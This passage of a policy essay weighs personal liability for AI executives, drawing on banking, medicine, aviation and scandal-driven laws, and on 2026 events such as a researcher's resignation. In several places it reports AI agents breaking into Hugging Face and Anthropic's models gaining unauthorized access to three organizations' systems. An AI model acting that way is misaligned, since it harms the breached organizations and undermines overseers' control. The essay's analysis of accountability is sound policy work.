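|---|---|---|---|
| After any accident | 2% | 0.5% | About $333 million |
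| After an accident, but only if there was no delay | 2% | 0 | $250 million |
| For the hurried release itself, which the regulator detects half the time | 50% | 0 | $10 million |

Real executives also fear disgrace and prison, so smaller fines might be enough. But a penalty for an unlikely accident has to be enormous to outweigh an almost certain bonus, while a modest one can deter conduct that a regulator is likely to discover. Baker's comparison to drunk driving is strongest here, because police don't wait for a drunk driver to hit someone. However, a regulator has to be able to recognize a hurried release, or define the offence more narrowly, for example as releasing a system without answering the safety team's findings.

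### What an executive can actually prevent

The chief executive in the warehouse case could have delayed the release, restricted what the agent could do or paid for more tests. But ordering employees to make the agent safe would not have been enough, because, as Weil stresses, nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend. Liability is therefore most likely to affect when and how widely a company releases a system.

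Delaying a release doesn't always reduce the total risk. If a rival releases an equally dangerous agent the same week, one executive's caution mostly changes which company causes an accident. A liability rule that applies to every developer in a large market avoids much of this problem. It has less effect on a foreign developer with no assets in that market, or on a business that switches off a safety control after buying the product.

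### Whether the executive feels the penalty

The company or its insurer usually pays when an executive loses a lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell's example shows why this is worse than paying the executive a higher salary. The employee gets extra pay for taking on the risk of a fine but still loses $100,000 after an accident, and so still has a reason to be careful. If the company promised to reimburse the fine, the employee would again lose only about $32,000 and would stop taking care.

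The best evidence that personal liability changes decisions comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Traditionally, a failed banker's creditors could claim property his wife had brought to the marriage. States then passed laws protecting wives' property, but only for couples who married afterwards. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

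The bankers who married after the laws took more risks. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Men who married later may have differed in other ways, but the effects were largest for those whose liability fell the most, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

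This supports the idea that executives respond to personal losses, at least when they make the risky decisions themselves and nobody reimburses them. The finding applies less well to AI companies. A banker could judge fairly well whether a borrower would repay, while an AI executive may have little idea how likely an agent is to break into other systems. A bad loan also hurt the banker's own bank, whereas much of the harm from AI falls on strangers. Modern executives have insurance that these bankers lacked, and they can still put assets in a spouse's name.

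### Ten years of the British regime

To try to ensure that managers bear their own penalties, British regulators forbid banks to pay the fines the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on them. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) draws on interviews, regulatory data and a survey of 140 firms. In the survey, 94% of senior managers said the regime had changed behavior for the better, and about 95% of firms reported a positive effect on individuals.

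These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because the firms were answering their own regulator, which was evaluating its own policy, and were describing behavior rather than failures avoided. The regulator also had no similar foreign regime of the same age to compare with Britain's. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the financial institutions under the regime. The regulator acknowledged that it could not tell whether the regime had led banks to cut executives' pay more often after things went wrong, and that firms made little use of the formal notices that report misconduct to regulators.

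Regulators have imposed few penalties, which surprised lawyers, according to Huw Jones, who covered the evaluation for Reuters. The threat might work so well that managers seldom misbehave, or managers might have little to fear. Another explanation, from Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), is that the Prudential Regulation Authority regards the regime mainly as a tool for supervision. A supervisor who knows which manager is responsible for a problem can ask that person to fix it. If most of the regime's benefit comes from this, an AI law could get much of it by requiring companies to name who is responsible for what, even if it seldom punished anyone.

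The government and the two regulators now aim to cut the regime's burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. Most of the changes in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) took effect on April 24, 2026, including changes to the responsibilities maps and the rules on replacing absent managers. Forvis Mazars, in its own *PS26/6*, expects new legislation to remove the requirement that firms recertify less senior staff every year. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025), HM Treasury gave economic growth and unnecessary paperwork as its reasons for the reforms. The reforms suggest that much of the paperwork added little, which matters to anyone considering a similar regime for AI, but they don't show that personal accountability failed.

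### When people respond with paperwork

American doctors offer a large test of how professionals act when they can be sued for mistakes. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) compared elderly heart patients in states that had limited malpractice liability with similar patients in states that had not. The limits reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9% and had no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to order treatment that did little for patients.

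Most of these doctors had insurance, so the study also suggests that liability can influence people who won't pay the damages themselves. A lawsuit still takes years and can damage a reputation. An AI executive might react similarly by commissioning long safety reports that would look good in court. Some would be useful, but lawyers and engineers may disagree about what makes a good test.

Executives who must certify something may also shift their misconduct to areas the certificate doesn't cover. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies did less of the accounting manipulation that auditors look for, but more often changed the business itself to meet profit targets, for example by cutting research. The Act also made many other changes, so certification may not be the cause. For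 AI, the equivalent might be a developer that tests its public products thoroughly but runs its riskiest agents internally, where a rule about releases doesn't apply.

Concealment is the more serious worry, and it can occur without personal liability. In an August 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta said he was taken aback by how far Google went to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants", though he declined to sanction the company. Hamdani and Klement, two law professors, argue that harsh penalties on a professional firm can discourage it from monitoring for misconduct. People may not want to find a problem that could destroy their employer. Personal liability could make executives more reluctant to investigate, because they would also be protecting themselves.

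### What pilots and nurses report

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The US aviation regulator created a confidential reporting system in the mid-1970s and had NASA run it. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. A pilot who reports within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension for unintentionally breaking a rule. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

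Denmark's experience gives a rough idea of how much such protection can increase reporting. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity for most of the incidents they reported. The national air traffic control company received about 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be credited to immunity alone. In the Netherlands, reports from controllers fell by about half after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near collision at Amsterdam's airport in 1998, according to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. Both are simple before-and-after comparisons, but the changes were large and in the expected directions.

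Harm can go unreported for reasons other than fear. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events in which Medicare patients were harmed. For 62% of the events, hospital staff had not thought there was anything to report, so immunity wouldn't have helped.

Safety specialists call the compromise between punishment and openness "just culture". In the version David Marx introduced to American hospitals in 2001, a manager consoles someone who made an honest mistake, coaches someone who drifted into a risky habit and punishes someone who consciously disregarded a serious danger. The outcome isn't supposed to matter, so two nurses who make the same slip should get the same treatment, even if one slip is harmless and the other kills a patient. Participants in Lima and colleagues' hospital experiment assigned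 blame in the opposite way.

People can still disagree about which category an act belongs in. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. She admitted the error at once. Prosecutors said she had recklessly ignored several warnings. Nurses' organizations said that prosecuting a mistake would discourage others from reporting theirs. In 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and neglect, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

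### Reporting an AI near miss

In the Hugging Face break-in, just culture would probably protect the on-call staff who decided that OpenAI's test could continue, provided they told the truth about it afterwards. It would not protect a manager who understood the alert and hid it. Just culture was designed mainly for frontline workers such as pilots and nurses, so it fits safety staff better than chief executives. It still allows punishing an executive who knowingly ignores a danger, because it treats that as reckless.

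If regulators can use an employee's report to punish an executive, the executive has a reason to discourage reporting. But barring regulators from using reports this way may let an executive escape punishment because an employee was honest. A sensible compromise is to protect the employee who reports and to penalize suppressing a report more heavily than whatever it would have revealed. Denmark similarly gives immunity to people who report and punishes those who don't.

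Current AI rules mostly require companies to report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the Act's reporting duty is limited enough that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret it with its purpose in mind. The institute points to the same risk with a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

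An aviation-style incident reporting system would need changes to work for AI. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a few companies build the most powerful models, and rivals might easily recognize which company an incident came from. Pilots also usually know when two planes have come too close, whereas an AI agent can break into a system without anyone at the developer noticing. Protection for people who report must therefore come with a duty to monitor.

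### Writing the warning down, or leaving

The safety researcher who wrote the warehouse memo would have more influence if the chief executive could be fined for ignoring it. The executive might then ask for another test before signing anything. But the company's lawyers might also suggest raising such concerns by phone. A researcher who still puts a warning in writing may lose a promotion, while one who keeps quiet is unlikely to be blamed, because there would be no record of the concern.

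If safety staff were liable, they could protect themselves by warning about everything, and the executive would struggle to pick out the memo about the break-in from a hundred others. The model clause for the warehouse case avoids this by putting the fine on whoever can stop the release.

Personal liability can also protect people who give warnings. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. A similar penalty at an AI company could make it safer for researchers to put warnings in writing, and it wouldn't require anyone to predict what a model will do.

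The evidence on whether liability drives people away is thin and comes mostly from banks. Before the British regime began, bankers warned that it would make senior posts harder to fill. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that this nervousness had faded by 2020, but it also heard concerns that cautious firms might appoint people much like the executives they already had. AI companies may have more trouble, because a head of AI safety has very little accepted practice to follow, while a bank's risk officer has decades of it. A conscientious candidate who expects to be blamed for failures that nobody knows how to prevent could reasonably turn the job down, and the company might then hire someone who worries less.

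## Whether blaming individuals helps or delays new rules

Blame can also change how AI companies behave through legislation. An angry public may push politicians to pass rules that bind every developer, including those whose leaders are not well known.

One claim is that blaming an individual delays new rules by satisfying the public's wish for action. When a chief executive resigns or goes to prison, voters feel that somebody has dealt with the problem, but the conditions behind it stay the same. The opposite claim is that blaming an individual helps by making an abstract harm political. Far more people will write to a senator about a rich man who ignored a warning than about how a company rewards an AI agent in training.

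If blaming individuals satisfies the public's demand for action, support for new rules should fall once someone is punished, and people who hear about a culprit should want less regulation than people who hear about the conditions that led to the harm. If blame creates that demand, bills that had stalled for years should pass soon after a scandal with a famous culprit, and similar harms without one should stay unregulated. Both could be true at different times, since people may stay angry while a culprit seems to be escaping punishment and lose interest once the culprit is punished.

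### News about people and news about conditions

The best-known evidence for the first claim comes from television news. In *Is Anyone Responsible?*, Iyengar (1991) distinguished episodic stories, which show a particular event or person, from thematic ones, which describe general conditions. American networks mostly broadcast episodic stories, which made up 89% of their crime stories and 74% of their terrorism stories between 1981 and 1986.

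In his experiments, people watched a news report and then said who was responsible for the problem. Some saw a report about a particular family in financial trouble, while others saw a general report on poverty from which the researchers had cut all footage of poor people. The first group tended to hold poor people responsible for poverty, and the second tended to hold society responsible. Prinz, in *Is Anyone Responsible?*, a 1992 review of the book, adds that episodic coverage, which focuses on particular cases, raised support for the death penalty and military intervention when the subject was crime and terrorism, but reduced support for government programs when the subject was poverty.

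Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, point out several weaknesses in Iyengar's work. Iyengar took the reports from real broadcasts, so the two versions differed in much more than whether they showed a person. Results also varied a lot from one comparison to another, and viewers who saw an unemployed white man were less likely to blame poverty on the poor. The evidence that ideas about responsibility affect opinions of leaders and policies was mainly correlational. In Ostfeld and Mutz's own experiment, on immigration, reading about an identified victim made white Americans more supportive only if the victim closely resembled them, and less supportive if the victim was different.

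Other research has found effects in the opposite direction. *Political news with a personal touch* (Boukes, 2015) reports an experiment in which television news with a human interest angle made viewers hold the government more responsible, which lowered their support for spending cuts. *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (Boukes, 2022) compares Dutch coverage of the economic crisis with survey answers from a panel of 3,270 people. Episodic coverage led people to hold individual citizens less responsible for the crisis, which contradicts Iyengar. It also led people, mainly those with right-wing economic views, to hold politicians less responsible, which fits his theory.

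This is hard to apply to AI executives because the people in most of these stories had no power. Unlike a report on one poor family, which directs attention away from the government, a report on Sam Altman directs it toward someone who runs a company. News about a single user is more like these stories. A report on one teenager's conversations with ChatGPT might lead viewers to blame the parents, which would protect the executives.

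An unpublished paper by Simmons (2019) is more relevant because respondents judged both a police officer involved in a shooting and the officer's superiors. Some read about the officer's excellent record, and others read about racial differences between the police department and the community. The evidence that what they read affected their judgments was inconclusive, but respondents' own race and ideology made a significant difference.

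In Iyengar's research on crime, viewers who saw a news story about a particular crime stayed interested in government action, but they wanted harsher action against offenders. Nobody appears to have tested whether this carries over to AI. If it does, stories about a reckless chief executive would raise support for prison terms more than support for outside audits.

### Individual choices and systemic reform

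Behavioral scientists tried for years to reduce problems such as obesity and climate change by altering individual choices, for example with reminders and default options. Chater and Loewenstein long supported this work, but in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023) they argue that it was a mistake. They say the results were small and the work led researchers and officials to treat problems as failings of individuals (the i-frame) when they needed to change the system of rules and incentives (the s-frame). Companies that oppose regulation have encouraged this focus on individuals. The oil company BP, for instance, popularized the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

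Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho had already tested for displacement. In six experiments published in 2019, people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose to enroll households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the tax seem less costly and explained how little the default would achieve.

In one of the dozens of commentaries published with Chater and Loewenstein's article, Jiaying Zhao and Frances Chen argued that work on individual behavior can strengthen systemic reform. An earlier study by Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber supports their view. It found that focusing on people's own sustainable behavior rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Andreas and Jabakhanji (2023), in *The I-frame vs. S-frame*, blame neoliberalism for leading the behavioral sciences astray.

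Dismissing an executive could displace reform in a similar way to asking consumers to recycle, although the two differ. A dismissal requires little of the public, and people may overestimate what it achieves, as they apparently did with the green default. If so, telling them how little a dismissal changes should keep them interested in rules. But Hood and colleagues found that newspapers blamed ministers no less on the day after a sacking or a resignation, so the public may be harder to satisfy than this argument assumes.

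### Scandals that led to statutes

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland found that these events influenced policy more where organized experts had proposals ready, as with earthquakes, than where nobody did, as with hurricanes.

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, there was both a person to blame and a proposal for new rules. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and public blame centered on its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, who admitted drinking before the voyage. Congress had already argued about liability for oil spills for about 15 years. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made shipowners pay for spills without proof of fault and required new tankers to have double hulls. By then a jury had cleared Hazelwood of operating the ship while drunk and convicted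 him only of negligently discharging oil.

Enron is the best-documented case involving executives. The energy trading company went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its chairman Kenneth Lay, former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling and former finance chief Andrew Fastow soon became notorious. At a Senate hearing in February 2002, Lay declined to testify to avoid incriminating himself, and senators denounced him one after another. The House passed an accounting bill in April, but the accounting industry opposed a tougher one in the Senate. On June 25, the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses. The Senate passed its bill 97–0 three weeks later, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30.

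Besides making executives certify their companies' accounts, the Act created a board to oversee auditors of public companies, which largely ended their self-regulation. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Congress made these changes to the system before prosecutors had charged Lay, Skilling or Fastow. That timing fits both the claim that villains create demand for rules and the idea that the demand lasts only as long as the villains go unpunished.

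Other pressures besides blame of executives helped the Sarbanes-Oxley Act pass. Share prices were falling, an election was four months away, and the WorldCom scandal had shown that Enron was not an isolated case. In a 2005 article, the law professor Roberta Romano argued that Congress hurriedly adopted old proposals, several of which research suggested would not work.

Blaming a well-known executive does not guarantee a new law. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a company whose blood-testing machines did not work as she claimed. Laboratories could sell tests they had designed themselves without FDA approval, and Theranos used this gap. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. That December, Congress passed its year-end spending package without including a bill to close the gap. The FDA then wrote its own rule, which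 a federal court struck down in 2025. Laboratories had lobbied hard against the change, and that lobbying explains the failure to close the gap at least as well as public satisfaction with the verdict does.

Blaming a villain can also lead to rules that fit the villain better than the problem. During his 1976 presidential campaign, Ronald Reagan spoke at every stop about a Chicago woman who he said had "80 names, 30 addresses, 12 social security cards". *Framing the Poor* (Rose and Baumgartner, 2012) analyzed newspaper stories about American poverty from 1960 to 2008. Stories that portrayed the poor as lazy or dishonest, or welfare as harmful, grew from less than 10% of the coverage to become the most common kind. As the coverage changed, government spending became less generous relative to the severity of poverty. The study can't establish why the coverage changed, and other things may have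 influenced both the coverage and the spending. Still, the history is a reason to worry that Congress could respond to one reckless AI founder with a law that jails founders but does nothing about businesses that switch off safety controls.

### What came before and after Coxon's warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and said neither company was acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). According to *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026), Coxon alleged that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while privately fearing that AI could kill everyone. He also wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel trapped, because they think less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down.

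*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge in public attention to the risks of AI.

Several bills and commitments appeared around this time, but some came before the resignation:

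- **July:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. Anthropic later discloses that its own models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.
- **August 10:** Representative Greg Casar's office sends Anthropic questions about those incidents.
- **September 3:** Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announce a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new regulator has set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.
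- **September 8:** Coxon resigns. By the next day, Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have introduced a bill to monitor the use of AI in AI research.
- **September 29:** AI executives sign the White House accord.
- **September 30 and October 1:** The Senate holds a hearing on AI liability, and Senators Hawley and Murphy announce their bill on AI agents.

Coxon can't have caused the Sanders–Casar bill, which came five days before he resigned. He may have influenced the accord and the later bills, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The summer's break-ins probably contributed to everything on this list, including the resignation, since Coxon cited them. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February with a similar warning, and reportedly no comparable run of bills followed. A resignation may therefore have more effect when the public has just seen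 an example of the danger.

The September debate was mainly about structures. Coxon accused two companies and said no single leader could stop the race between them. He hoped American labs would agree to control the pace, and suggested that "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" might be necessary. The consumer group Public Citizen put corporations in the headline of its response, *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*. Huamani's and Hajdari's articles carried a picture of Anthropic's logo, as did Nolan's (2026) first-day report, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. None of the three pictures showed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

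The story still centered on a person, Coxon, but nobody was blaming him for the danger. The second claim may therefore be half right. An abstract harm may need a person before it becomes a political issue, but that person could be a witness or a victim instead of someone to blame. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI over her son's death, had campaigned for it.

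### Episodes aimed at individuals

The table compares September 2026 with episodes in which people blamed or attacked particular individuals.

| Episode | Who was the target | What changed for them | What changed in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's warning, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and the race between them | No leader is known to have lost a job | A voluntary accord and several bills |
| Garcia's lawsuit, 2024 | Character.AI, its two founders and Google | They settled on undisclosed terms | California's chatbot law of 2025, which binds companies |
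| Florida and Texas lawsuits, 2026 | Altman and OpenAI | Altman must defend himself; no court has ruled on his liability | None so far, though both states want court orders |
| Attack on Altman's home, 2026 | Altman | A fire at his gate and greater fear for his family | None known to result from it |
| Anger in Saline Township, 2026 | The township board | The treasurer resigned after threats | None known; the settlement let the data center go ahead |
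| Enron, 2001–2006 | Lay, Skilling and Fastow | Fastow pleaded guilty; a jury convicted the other two | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 |
| Theranos, 2015–2025 | Holmes | Prison | An attempt to close the gap in testing rules failed |

Violence and threats have the worst record here. The lawsuits against Altman are too recent to judge, but they have not stopped Congress from proposing rules for AI companies. The first claim would predict that they would, if naming a culprit were enough. Nobody has punished Altman, so the claim's prediction about what happens after a punishment is untested for AI. The table can't settle the matter because its cases are well known rather than randomly chosen. A fair test would also include scandals that few people remember, with and without a villain, and count how many led to a law.

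The accord may be more likely than any of the lawsuits to displace new rules. It lets both the government and the companies say they have acted, although it sets no penalties. If the bills now stall, one possible reason is that a voluntary promise satisfied legislators more than having someone to blame did.

### Remedies that need no culprit

Some remedies work whether or not anyone can identify the right person to blame, but passing them may still take a scandal. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which combined strict liability with a compensation fund, passed only after more than a year of news about the Exxon Valdez captain's drinking.

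Strict liability would let the warehouse company recover its losses without proving what the chief executive knew. But the company might never learn what the executive knew, because a developer that expects to lose under this rule can settle early and keep its records private. The firms that lost only their slots might still get nothing.

A compensation fund suits small losses like theirs, because victims can claim without going to court. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury if it is on an official list and appeared within a set time. The payment for a death is still $250,000, the amount Congress chose in 1986. The tax is also the same for careful and careless manufacturers. An AI fund could avoid that problem by paying victims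 first and then recovering the money from the developer, as the oil spill fund does with polluters.

Victims may want more than money. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, a federal fund offered payments to families who gave up the right to sue the airlines, and nearly all eligible families accepted. The law professor Gillian Hadfield later studied how people had made this choice. Many felt they had given up more than a chance of higher damages. They had wanted to learn what had happened, to see a public finding about who was responsible, and to help make sure that something changed.

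An independent investigator could at least establish and report what happened. The NTSB can demand records after a transport accident and publishes its findings, but it can't fine anyone or compensate victims, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. AI has no equivalent body, so outsiders often have to rely on the company's own account. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its three incidents, Casar (2026) complained that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" the company's assurance about its safeguards while it withheld the logs. An investigator with the power to demand those logs could check the assurance without accusing anybody. Investigators still sometimes fault individuals, as the NTSB did with the Uber safety driver.

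These remedies leave out public condemnation. The warehouse company could receive full payment and an accurate report while the developer's chief executive kept the job and faced no official judgement. Nothing is lost if a manager had hidden the memo and the executive had no reason to suspect it. But if the executive had told the safety team to stop sending memos, the loss is considerable, because no public body would have said that the executive did something wrong.
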